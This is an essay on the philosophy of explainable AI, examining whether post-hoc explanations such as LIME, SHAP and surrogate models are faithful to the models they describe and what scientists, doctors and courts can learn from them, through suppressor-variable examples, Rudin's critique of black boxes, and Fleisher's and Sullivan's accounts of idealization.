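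Other methods have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for what common methods return in a similar two-class problem with correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all involved the suppressor. Looking only at the most important features would not remove it, because a suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

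Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to tests of faithfulness. A common test is to remove a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. In the example, setting X₂ to its average of 0 raises f's mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing 0, so an explanation that credits X₂ passes. Haufe and colleagues count this against the test, but it seems to be the right result for a test of faithfulness, since f uses the entry for X₂. The mistake is to infer from this result that X₂ is related to Y.

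They might reply that "use" is the wrong word. The output of f equals Y, so it is independent of X₂. If X₂ rose in the real world, X₁ would fall by the same amount and the output would not change. But overwriting only the entry for X₂ changes the output by the same amount as the entry. So f uses X₂ to remove the influence of X₂ from X₁. A feature attribution cannot express this, because it gives each feature a single number.

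A faithful explanation of an accurate model can mislead doctors and auditors. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses. A clinician who saw that sex was important to the model might wrongly conclude that it affects the disease. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be exploiting it or removing its influence from another feature.

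Some methods do have the statistical association property under certain conditions. One such method, Pattern, gives each feature its covariance with the model's output, which in the example is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. But Pattern is not faithful to the model. In the earlier example of f(x) = x₁, it gives an importance of 0.8 to x₂, which the model does not use.

Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for the uses they discuss. They are right that it is not sufficient, because the X-ray markers were strongly associated with the diagnosis in the training data, and a method with the property could still have highlighted them. But it may not be necessary either. Suppose that half of all people have gene variant A, half independently have variant B, and people get a disease exactly when they have one variant but not the other. The disease is then equally common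 in people with and without A, and in people with and without B. A method with the property would have to give both variants zero importance, although together they determine who gets the disease. Haufe and colleagues include unknown interactions between genes among the discoveries people hope to make with explanation methods.

### What scientists can still learn

Some philosophers are more hopeful, because scientists rarely have only a model and an explanation. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, limits what people can understand with the model more than opacity does. Sullivan draws a comparison with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents who mildly prefer similar neighbours move house until the city is segregated. What the model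 can teach us about real segregation depends on whether real people choose homes in this way, not on how a programmer implements it. Without evidence that they do, the model provides only a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes something that could cause segregation. With enough evidence, it can support a *how-actually* explanation. In later work, Sullivan adds that the inner details of a machine-learning model matter less than the higher-level features it relies on, which a faithful attribution can identify.

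Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) illustrates the point with AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions can give biologists *objectual understanding*, a better grasp of proteins as a subject and of how facts about them connect. They do not give *explanatory understanding* of why a protein folds as it does, because AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape without describing the folding process. Räz and Beisbart think that explanatory understanding also requires scientists to understand how the network works.

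Boge and Mosig think it is enough to know what a network has learned. They cite particle physicists who statistically removed certain physical quantities from a network's data and found that its performance collapsed. The network had evidently been using those quantities, although the experiment did not show how it stored them. If Oh and Jin are right, knowing what a network has learned and how it stores it is not enough, since even a complete account of the network would not by itself tell us about the world.

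Boge and Mosig do not claim otherwise. They hold that explanations can advance science when researchers combine them with background knowledge to form a hypothesis about the world, and then test that hypothesis. A good test separates the hypothesis H from a rival H′ that explains the existing data equally well. It looks for new evidence E that H predicts and H′ rules out or makes very unlikely. Bayes' theorem shows why this works:

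$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(H'\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid H')}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(H')}$$

If E has a probability of 95 per cent under H and 5 per cent under H′, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of H by 19. The same formula shows why testing at more hospitals could not expose a shortcut that works everywhere. Both hypotheses predict that the network will succeed at the next hospital, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same.

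Their most successful example comes from drug research, where chemists want to know why some compounds act on two target molecules in the body and others on only one. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to tell the two kinds of compound apart, then used Shapley values to find the chemical features behind the "dual-target" predictions. In some compounds, these features formed a recognisable part of the molecule, such as caffeine. This suggested that the caffeine structure causes some compounds to act on two targets, which is a claim about chemistry rather than the random forests. The researchers searched the literature and found an earlier study in which a different class of compounds containing caffeine acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor.

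The evidence that caffeine causes dual-target activity is weaker than Boge and Mosig suggest when they call a connection between the two the only reasonable explanation left. The models misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine as dual-target, which is good evidence that the models relied on caffeine. Taken at face value, these compounds also show that caffeine is not enough to make a compound act on two targets. The literature search found compounds that fit the hypothesis, but it included no comparison with similar compounds without caffeine. Boge and Mosig suggest stronger tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both targets, or comparing large and varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine.

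A study of type 2 diabetes came closer to a direct test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes how Klein and colleagues trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used explanations to decide what to measure. They then measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of patients with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This finding is about the tissue, so it would stand even if the explanations had been unfaithful. The idea that fat cells impair the islets is still a hypothesis.

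Without further evidence, a faithful explanation of a reliable model therefore supports only modest conclusions about the world. The features the model relies on must, taken together, carry information about the outcome in the populations where researchers have tested it. We can't conclude anything about any single feature, as X₂ shows. An explanation can also suggest a hypothesis, but Oh and Jin think that even a candidate hypothesis needs some outside support, such as agreement with existing theory or a way to test it, because otherwise it could just as well be an accident of the training data. A claim about the mechanism requires much more, usually an experiment on the phenomenon itself or independent knowledge of how it works.

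Dr Jill can use the heart-rate explanation in this way. It gives her a reason to ask what could speed up the heart of a patient at rest, and a hormone imbalance is one possibility. A hormone test would probably be abnormal if Jack has an imbalance and normal if he doesn't, and the result would come from his blood instead of from f.

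## Must an explanation match how the model computes, or only what it outputs?

Dr Jill can use the heart-rate explanation as a lead only if it is true of f, and it is not obvious what that takes. Someone who thought that the row-adding program for counting cans used the formula would predict every total correctly and be wrong about every step. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how closely an explanation has to match the model. There are three grades of match:

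- **Agreement on observed inputs:** the explanation implies the model's output for every case in a set of records.
- **Agreement on altered inputs:** it still implies the right output when someone changes the inputs at will, even to combinations that no record contains.
- **Agreement in computation:** it correctly describes the steps by which the model gets from input to output.

A complete and correct description of the steps implies the right output for every input, altered or not. The reverse does not hold.

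### Telling the grades apart

Subhash and colleagues give the general form of fidelity as the average loss between the outputs of the model f and the surrogate g:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}L\bigl(f(x),\,g(x)\bigr)$$

D is the chosen set of inputs, and the loss L measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by their squared difference. A lower average loss means higher fidelity. If L is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't, the average is the share of inputs on which g disagrees with f. If D is the hospital's records, the formula measures agreement on observed inputs, and adding altered records to D extends the measurement to those. But the formula uses only f's outputs, so no choice of D or L can make it measure whether g computes its outputs the way f does. As Subhash and colleagues point out, such a measure is not specific to explanations, since it compares two functions.

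Suppose the model is again f(x) = x₁, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record instead of merely correlated. One surrogate, g₁, outputs x₁, and another, g₂, outputs x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | f | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), in the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), in the records | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3), new but with equal features | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0), altered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both surrogates have an average loss of 0 on the records, and more records of the same kind would not change this. The single altered input (1, 0) shows that g₂ is wrong, but it may describe a case that could never occur. Interventional Shapley values have the same difficulty.

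However, altering the inputs cannot always show how a model computes its output. Suppose another model diagnoses a disease exactly when a patient's heart rate is above 90 and their potassium is below 3.5. A *heart-first* procedure checks the heart rate, returns "no disease" if it is 90 or lower, and checks the potassium only if it is higher. A *potassium-first* procedure does the same in the opposite order. Both give the same output for every possible record, so we cannot tell which one the model uses by changing the inputs and comparing outputs. But if a patient has a heart rate of 64 and a potassium level of 4.2, each procedure stops after its first check, so the potassium-first procedure never reads the heart rate. The explanation "It cleared you because your heart rate is normal" therefore correctly describes what the heart-first procedure did, but not what the potassium-first procedure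 did.

### What the theories of explanation require

Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have debated what an explanation is. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the main theories apply to neural networks as they do to anything else in science. These theories differ in how closely an explanation must match what it explains.

For Carl Hempel, an explanation is a sound deductive argument whose conclusion is what is to be explained, and at least one of its essential premises must be a law or something like one. Dr Jill might argue that f diagnoses the disease in every patient like Jack whose heart rate is above 90, that Jack's is 96, and that f therefore diagnosed it in him. A law is usually supposed to hold even in cases that never happened. "The output equals x₂" is true of every record in the worked example, but it fails on the input (1, 0).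 Hempel's theory therefore requires an explanation to match the model's outputs on altered inputs, at least in the cases the law covers, but not to match how the model computes them. Hempel also allowed statistical laws that only make the outcome probable, so his theory would admit a surrogate that is usually right.

Hempel's theory soon turned out to be inadequate, according to *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024). One well-known problem is that it allows explanations to include irrelevant facts. If f diagnoses the disease in every patient like Jack with a heart rate above 90, it also does so in every such patient whom a nurse examined on a Tuesday. Someone could validly derive Jack's diagnosis from the law about Tuesdays, although the day had nothing to do with it.

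Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* is more permissive. A scientific theory has to be *empirically adequate*, meaning that it fits the observable phenomena, but its claims about unobservable things need not be true. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, treat the model itself as the theory. A network that accurately predicts a property of molecules then contains empirically adequate knowledge about molecules, which van Fraassen considers the main aim of science. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, instead treat a surrogate as a theory of the model. The surrogate must match the model on every observation so far, and a documented procedure must repair it whenever a new observation contradicts it. This requirement is stricter than that of ordinary surrogate modelling, which tolerates some error on observed cases, but it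 does not guarantee a match on unobserved ones. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate captures the model's "true reasoning".

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues built a surrogate for a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes by physical measurements. The surrogate consists of boxes, each of which assigns an output to a range of feature values. After 1,671 observations and 328 repairs, it had 72 boxes. By design, it matched the network on everything it had processed, but on new abalone it matched 87 per cent of the time.

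Müller and colleagues say that matching a model's outputs gives us no reason to think a decision tree works the way the model does. They therefore let each box use only the features that LIME or a similar method marks as important. They call this a *pragmatic virtue*, van Fraassen's term for a reason to prefer a theory because it is useful, not because it is true. When LIME found no supporting features for 56 per cent of the cases in a breast cancer dataset, they considered themselves free to use another method.

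This understates what LIME contributes. LIME varies the features separately, so in the worked example it would give x₂ almost no weight. The researchers would then reject g₂, because they would have evidence from altered inputs that it is false of the model. The comparison with science also has a weakness, because van Fraassen had in mind things nobody can see, such as electrons. Anyone who can query a model can observe its output on a new input, and its owner can print every intermediate value.

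James Woodward's *interventionism* requires agreement on altered inputs explicitly. In Watson's statement of it, M causally explains an outcome Y if and only if:

1. M's generalizations are at least approximately accurate, and so are the observations that Y = y and X = x.
2. According to M, Y equals y under an intervention that sets X to x.
3. Some possible intervention would set X to a different value x′, and M correctly describes the different value y′ that Y would then take.

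In Jack's case, X could be the heart rate in his record and Y the output of f. If Dr Jill changes only the heart rate, from 96 to 64, and the diagnosis disappears as her explanation implies, all three conditions hold. The surrogate g₂ fails the third, because changing x₂ alone never changes f's output. Watson says that Dr Jill could also look for a real patient who is medically similar to Jack but has a different diagnosis. This would be weaker evidence, because if a fast heart rate and low potassium always occur together, any patient who lacks one also lacks the other.

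Woodward's conditions do not specify what X has to be. If X can only be an entry in the record, the heart-first and potassium-first procedures have exactly the same explanations. If X can also be a part of the program, their explanations differ, because disabling the step that reads potassium would stop the potassium-first procedure from clearing the patient with a heart rate of 64 but would not affect the heart-first procedure.

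Mechanistic theories require this kind of detail. According to Erasmus and colleagues, a mechanistic explanation identifies, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly bring about a phenomenon, like a textbook diagram of how a cell makes a protein. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges AI researchers to use strategies from the life sciences to uncover how networks are functionally organised. Rabiza names three strategies: decomposition, localization and recomposition. Roughly, researchers divide the network's task into functions, find where each takes place, and work out how they fit together. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it is a well-defined question how well an explanation fits a model. Research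 on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular step, has the same aim.

A computer chip also goes through physical steps, though, so it is not obvious which steps an explanation should describe. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, criticises accounts that treat the signals between a network's layers as causes. For Buijsman, a model is an abstract mathematical object that a chip implements, so explanations of it are not strictly causal, though they still describe how the output depends on the input. This is a good reason to leave out the electric currents but not the algorithm, since the heart-first and potassium-first procedures differ even though both are abstract. Räz's distinction between the function from inputs to outputs and the model that computes it is useful here.

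### What makes one explanation deeper than another

Buijsman had worked out an interventionist account of AI explanations in 2022, before turning to the mathematical view. On the 2022 account, explaining why f gave its output for the input X₁ takes a generalization G that is right about X₁ and about at least one other input X₂ with a different output:

$$|G(X_1)-f(X_1)|\le\delta,\qquad |G(X_2)-f(X_2)|\le\delta,\qquad f(X_1)\neq f(X_2)$$

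Here δ is the largest acceptable error. This rules out a bare counterfactual. "The window would not have broken if the ball had been slower" is helpful because it suggests a rule about speed and glass. "The window would not have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, because the ball would have dropped before reaching the window, but it teaches most people nothing.

An explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It can do this by being more accurate, covering a wider range of cases, or using more abstract variables. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is deeper than "because the card was scarlet", since it also implies that the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card. But an explanation can be too abstract. "Because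 the pigeon saw something red, or got food, or felt a tickle" covers still more cases but adds things irrelevant to this peck. Perfect fidelity does not guarantee depth either. A table of f's outputs for every possible input would never be wrong, but it would hardly tell anyone why f produced them.

A famous LIME output shows how this works in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that it relied on snow in the background. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, explains that most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and most of the huskies did not. Suppose the network mistakes a husky for a wolf, and LIME fits this surrogate for the probability of "wolf":

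$$g(z)=0.2+0.6\,z_{\text{snow}}+0.1\,z_{\text{ears}}$$

Each z is 1 if its part of the photograph is visible and 0 if the program has greyed it out. The surrogate gives 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.3 without the snow. If the network's outputs are close to these, the surrogate qualifies as an explanation on the 2022 account. But LIME's users often see only the photograph with the snow highlighted, which does not qualify because it shows which part mattered but not what the network would output if that part were different.

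Even the full surrogate is shallow, because it concerns patches of a single photograph. "The network outputs 'wolf' when there is snow in the background" would be deeper, since it uses a more abstract variable and covers other photographs. However, this generalization comes from the person looking at the patches, who could equally have thought of "when the background is white". Testing the network on a photograph of a husky on white sand could help decide between the two. "The wolves in the training photographs mostly stood in snow" is deeper still, because it applies to other networks trained on the same photographs and suggests how to fix them. None of these explanations describes any step of the network's computation, so an explanation can become deeper without getting closer to how the model works.

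### Reasons without the computation

Zerilli goes further and argues that an explanation meant to let people judge whether a decision was justified often need not reflect the computation at all. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations persuaded the majority, such as protecting a park, rather than see scans of the councillors' brains. Networks now make decisions in place of people and are opaque in much the same way as brains, so Zerilli sees no reason, in most cases, to hold networks to a higher standard than people.

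The argument draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess program's next move is much easier to predict by assuming that the program wants to win than by tracing its code. A network's counterparts of beliefs include the generalizations it has learned, such as that snow indicates a wolf. Zerilli thinks an explanation in these terms is often sufficient if it is brief and predicts the network's outputs, including outputs for new inputs, significantly better than chance. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone could simulate a system perfectly without understanding why it does anything. But the explanation may be highly idealized and need not represent the network's internal states. Anyone who learns that the network relied on snow can already see that its reason for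 outputting "wolf" was bad.

Zerilli allows for exceptions. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system need to know how it works. Knowing a system's reasons may not be enough either when it has found a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

Critics such as Cynthia Rudin, who objects to approximate explanations in general, want explanations to reflect what the model actually does. A case that Zerilli discusses gives them a good argument. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but does not use race as an input. Zerilli concedes that an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading", but considers it valuable as long as it predicts the scores, because it reflects a real correlation.

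The surrogate g₂ predicts just as well, but it is wrong about what the model uses. A defendant who received the explanation about race might claim that the model used race when it never had that information. The opposite error would be worse. If the model did use race and the explanation cited criminal history, the defendant might not challenge the score, and the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example would have no reason to doubt it. Zerilli argues that networks of this kind are too simple to have hidden motives, but the company that sells the network may have them, and it can choose which of two equally predictive explanations to give.

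This argument shows that an explanation should agree with the model on altered inputs, but not that it should match how the model computes its outputs. Whether a program checked a patient's heart rate or potassium first doesn't affect whether it was right to clear the patient, since the output would have been the same either way. Zerilli's conclusion therefore still holds if we replace the requirement that an explanation predict outputs with the stronger requirement that it correctly describe how the output depends on the input.

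Looking at the computation also helps in practice, because nobody can try every altered input. One network that Zerilli describes takes 80 variables about an offender. If each were only a yes-or-no question, there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible records, and checking them at a million per second would take about 38 billion years. Any feasible set of queries could easily miss a rule that applied only to a rare combination of answers, but the rule would still have to be somewhere in the network. Räz similarly points out that people with no interest in a model's inner workings may still need an explanation of its outputs that draws on those workings.

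### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Many tests of faithfulness use only inputs and outputs, although they are supposed to reveal something about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that researchers make to get from one to the other, without endorsing them:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a surrogate is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's, and that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions.
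- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more to the reasoning than others, and their contributions are independent of one another. Heat maps can then be faithful, and researchers can test one by erasing the parts it marks as most important and checking whether the decision changes.

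The model that checks heart rate and potassium is a counterexample to all three assumptions. The heart-first and potassium-first procedures make the same predictions in different ways, so a method that correctly reported the difference would count as unfaithful under the model assumption. The heart-first procedure clears a patient with a heart rate of 90 and a potassium level of 4.2 because of the heart rate, but it clears a patient with a heart rate of 91 and the same potassium level because of the potassium. A faithful account of the steps has to differ between these patients, even though their records are almost identical and the outputs are the same. If a patient has a heart rate of 96 and a potassium level of 3.1, replacing either value with a normal one removes the diagnosis, and replacing both has no further effect, so the two values don't contribute independently.

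Half of the model assumption is sound, since two models that use the same process must make the same predictions. A surrogate that disagrees with the model therefore cannot be a complete description of how the model works. However, high fidelity does not show that a surrogate describes the process correctly.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use these assumptions to show that a method is unfaithful by finding a case where it fails. They consider this unproductive. They argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it is bound to deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Instead, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for models that judge the sentiment of film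 reviews but not for models that answer questions, or for some inputs to a model but not others.

The surrogate g₂ would still be unfaithful if we measured faithfulness separately for each region of the input space. Its outputs exactly match the model's wherever the two features are equal, but even there it identifies the wrong feature. The argument that strict faithfulness is unattainable applies only to explanations meant to cover the model's whole reasoning process. For most models, "The model uses x₁ and not x₂" leaves out a great deal, but it can still be strictly true.

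## Can a simplified and strictly false explanation succeed?

A short statement about a model can be strictly true, but a surrogate implies many more claims about the model, and some of them are nearly always false. LIME's surrogate, for example, is a weighted sum of a few features, and few networks work that way. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers this a reason to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Several philosophers reply that many scientific models are false but still help people understand the world.

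### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes an explanation to be a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would be equal to the black box.
2. People could then use the explanation alone, and since they could understand it, the original would not have been a black box.
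3. Any explanation of a real black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. People who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* repeats the argument as a dilemma. If a second model is completely faithful to the first, the first model needs no explaining. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. The paper recommends that experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes instead.

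Like Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against strict faithfulness, this argument applies only to explanations of a whole model. Rudin notes that some rule-based models are large even though the explanation of each output is small. In a decision tree with thousands of branches, Jack's diagnosis might depend on three checks, and a list of those three would be true and much simpler than the tree. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because Dr Jill can enter Jack's record into both models and see whether they give the same diagnosis, though it is harder for her to find out whether they do so for the same reason.

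Rudin has a separate objection about reasons, based on a real dispute much like Zerilli's example about race. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

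Rudin recommends using models that people can understand in the first place. One such model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least a duty to report how well interpretable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the ban in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, and says this would probably rule out nearly all black boxes.

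Most of Rudin's evidence comes from data with meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data than by choosing between algorithms. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but thinks researchers can make even image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Where they can't, people still have to decide whether a false explanation is better than none.

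### Does an explanation have to be true?

Critics who raise the *rationalization objection* argue that a simplified and strictly false explanation is worse than none. They say that an explanation from a separate system only rationalizes the original system's output, much as a press officer might give good reasons for a decision he had no part in. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the objection and then answers it. The critics call such explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they provide "ersatz", because people wrongly believe that they understand the model. In one experiment that seems to support the critics, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

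The objection relies largely on *factivity*, the requirement that an explanation's statements be true. Without this requirement, as Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), we would have to accept Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of fire as scientific explanations. But he argues that explanations of complex models cannot meet it, because surrogates are false and nobody can follow how a network's weights turn the input features into an output.

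Páez's later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, also wrongly claims that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, on the grounds that many different settings would predict equally well. Many settings may fit the training data, but a trained network has only one of them, and its owner can print it. The difficulty is that the printout would be true but wouldn't help anyone. Oh takes up this problem from Beisbart and Räz, who call it the factivity dilemma: a completely accurate explanation is as opaque as the model, and a simpler one is partly false.

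Páez therefore proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which in the later chapter means being able to use a system successfully. Understanding is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but passengers can rely on it if it has the right lines, stations and connections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough".

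Some falsehoods undermine understanding more than others, as two examples discussed by Páez show. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring started the fire. The homeowner clearly doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse for that reason. I think the difference is that the homeowner has the wrong cause, whereas Newton's errors are far too small to matter to a bridge. A surrogate with potassium in the place of heart rate is like the belief in vandals, while one that slightly misstates the effect of heart rate is more like Newton's physics.

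Páez's main example of a surrogate that provides understanding is a short list of rules for predicting strokes. But Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues trained those rules on data about patients, not on another model's outputs. The rules are an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, so they do not show that a false surrogate can help anyone understand a black box.

### The black box as a thing to be modelled

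The philosopher Will Fleisher gave a more detailed reply in 2022, which Sullivan (2024) developed into a set of tests in *SIDEs*. Fleisher states the rationalization objection as an argument with three premises: explanation models do not compute the same function as the black box, they match its outputs imperfectly, and a model with both faults probably does not provide significant understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models often have both faults and still provide understanding.

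Such models contain *idealizations*, which are deliberate misrepresentations of the thing being modelled. The standard example is the ideal gas law, on the left below. On the right is the van der Waals equation, which is more accurate:

$$PV=nRT \qquad\qquad \Bigl(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\Bigr)(V-nb)=nRT$$

P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its temperature and n its amount, and R is a constant. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both, with b for the space and a for the attraction.

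A surrogate can be false in a similar way. Suppose f scores each patient 2h + t² and diagnoses the disease if the score is at least 5. Here h is how far the patient's heart rate is above 66, in tens of beats per minute, and t is the difference between the patient's temperature and 37°C. Jack's heart rate is 96, so h = 3. If his temperature is 37.2°C, f scores him 6.04. A surrogate g = 2h, which ignores temperature, is nearly right about him because it gives a score of 6.

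| Case | Simplified model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar |
| The same gas in a quarter of a litre | 99.8 bar | 62.1 bar |
| Jack, at 37.2°C | 6 | 6.04 |
| A patient with Jack's heart rate, at 41°C | 6 | 22 |

Each simplified model works well in one range and badly outside it. Fleisher describes three benefits of idealizations and argues that LIME's surrogates have all three.

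The most obvious benefit of a simplified explanation is that people can understand it. Some systems are so complicated that nobody could understand a fully accurate model of them. A person can work through a LIME surrogate with pen and paper, but could hardly do the same with a large network.

Idealizations can also show which factors make little or no difference. The assumption that molecules don't attract each other is so obviously false that a competent reader takes it as a sign that attraction hardly matters at low pressure. LIME similarly gives some features a weight of zero, or greys out parts of a photograph. In the example, Dr Jill can infer from the omission of temperature that it had almost no effect on Jack's score.

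Finally, an idealization can leave out things that make a difference, to focus attention on one causal pattern. Vampire bats, for example, feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Biologists use a model with asexual reproduction and an infinite population to explain how this could have evolved. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers affect real evolution, but including them would make it harder to see how bats benefit in the long run from returning favours. Fleisher thinks LIME's focus on small changes serves the same purpose. A very different temperature would have changed Jack's score, but someone refused a loan, for instance, usually wants to know which modest changes would have helped.

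These three benefits are only evidence that a falsehood is a useful idealization rather than a plain error, and the model must also predict well. LIME and SHAP often rank different features as most important, and Fleisher allows that successful uses of such methods may be rare. Fleisher concludes only that falsehood alone does not rule out understanding, not that current explanations are good. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* accepts this conclusion and adopts Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model.

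### Separating idealization from deception

Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not the problem in itself, but thinks Fleisher shows only what LIME aims at, not whether it succeeds. Some idealizations in science fail, such as one in a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021. To save computation, the model cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the cutoff was later dropped.

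Sullivan's framework, called SIDEs (for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), divides the evaluation into four stages:

- **Purpose:** what the explanation is for, such as understanding the model or helping people get a different decision.
- **Idealization practice:** which way of simplifying the researchers are using, and why it suits the purpose.
- **Ideals and rules:** what this practice values, and a test of whether the explanation achieves it.
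- **User-facing explanation:** whether the people who receive the explanation know what it is for and where its limits are.

An idealization succeeds if it passes every stage and the stages fit together. For the second stage, Sullivan provisionally assumes that explanation methods practise what Michael Strevens calls *minimalist idealization*, which distorts only the things that make no difference to the outcome. Sullivan then offers three possible rules for testing this. Let b be the black box, e the explanation model, X the full set of input features, and I the features that e treats as irrelevant:

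$$\textbf{map: } b(x)=e(x)\ \text{for all } x$$

$$\textbf{elimination: } b(X-Y)=b(X)\ \text{for all } Y\subset I$$

$$\textbf{prob: } P(\text{rule}(x))>t\ \text{for all } x$$

The map rule requires the two models to agree on every input. The elimination rule requires that removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leave the black box's decision unchanged. The prob rule relaxes either requirement so that it only has to hold with probability above some threshold t.

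The surrogate g = 2h fails the map rule. For a patient with a heart rate of 76 and a temperature of 41°C, f returns 18, which means a diagnosis, but g returns only 2. However, g passes the elimination rule for Jack. If Dr Jill replaces his temperature with the normal 37°C, f returns 6, which still means a diagnosis. A surrogate that used potassium and treated heart rate as irrelevant would fail the elimination rule, because replacing Jack's heart rate with 66 lowers his score to 0.04.

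Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP do badly on these rules. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best agreed with the black box about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often scored lower. LIME and SHAP might pass the relaxed version of the map rule, but Sullivan suspects that even an 80 per cent threshold is too low if the aim is to find what caused a decision. Sullivan has only indirect evidence for the elimination rule. Dylan Slack and colleagues hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, which suggests that the methods do not reliably identify what makes a difference.

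The map rule seems too strict, however. It would also reject the ideal gas law, which is badly wrong about dense gases but which Sullivan regards as a model of success. An 85 per cent agreement rate is a problem only if the disagreements fall where people want to use the explanation. The elimination rule is a fairer test, though it can't always identify a single explanation. If either a fast heart rate or low potassium would be enough for a diagnosis and Jack has both, an explanation that names only the heart rate passes, and so does one that names only the potassium.

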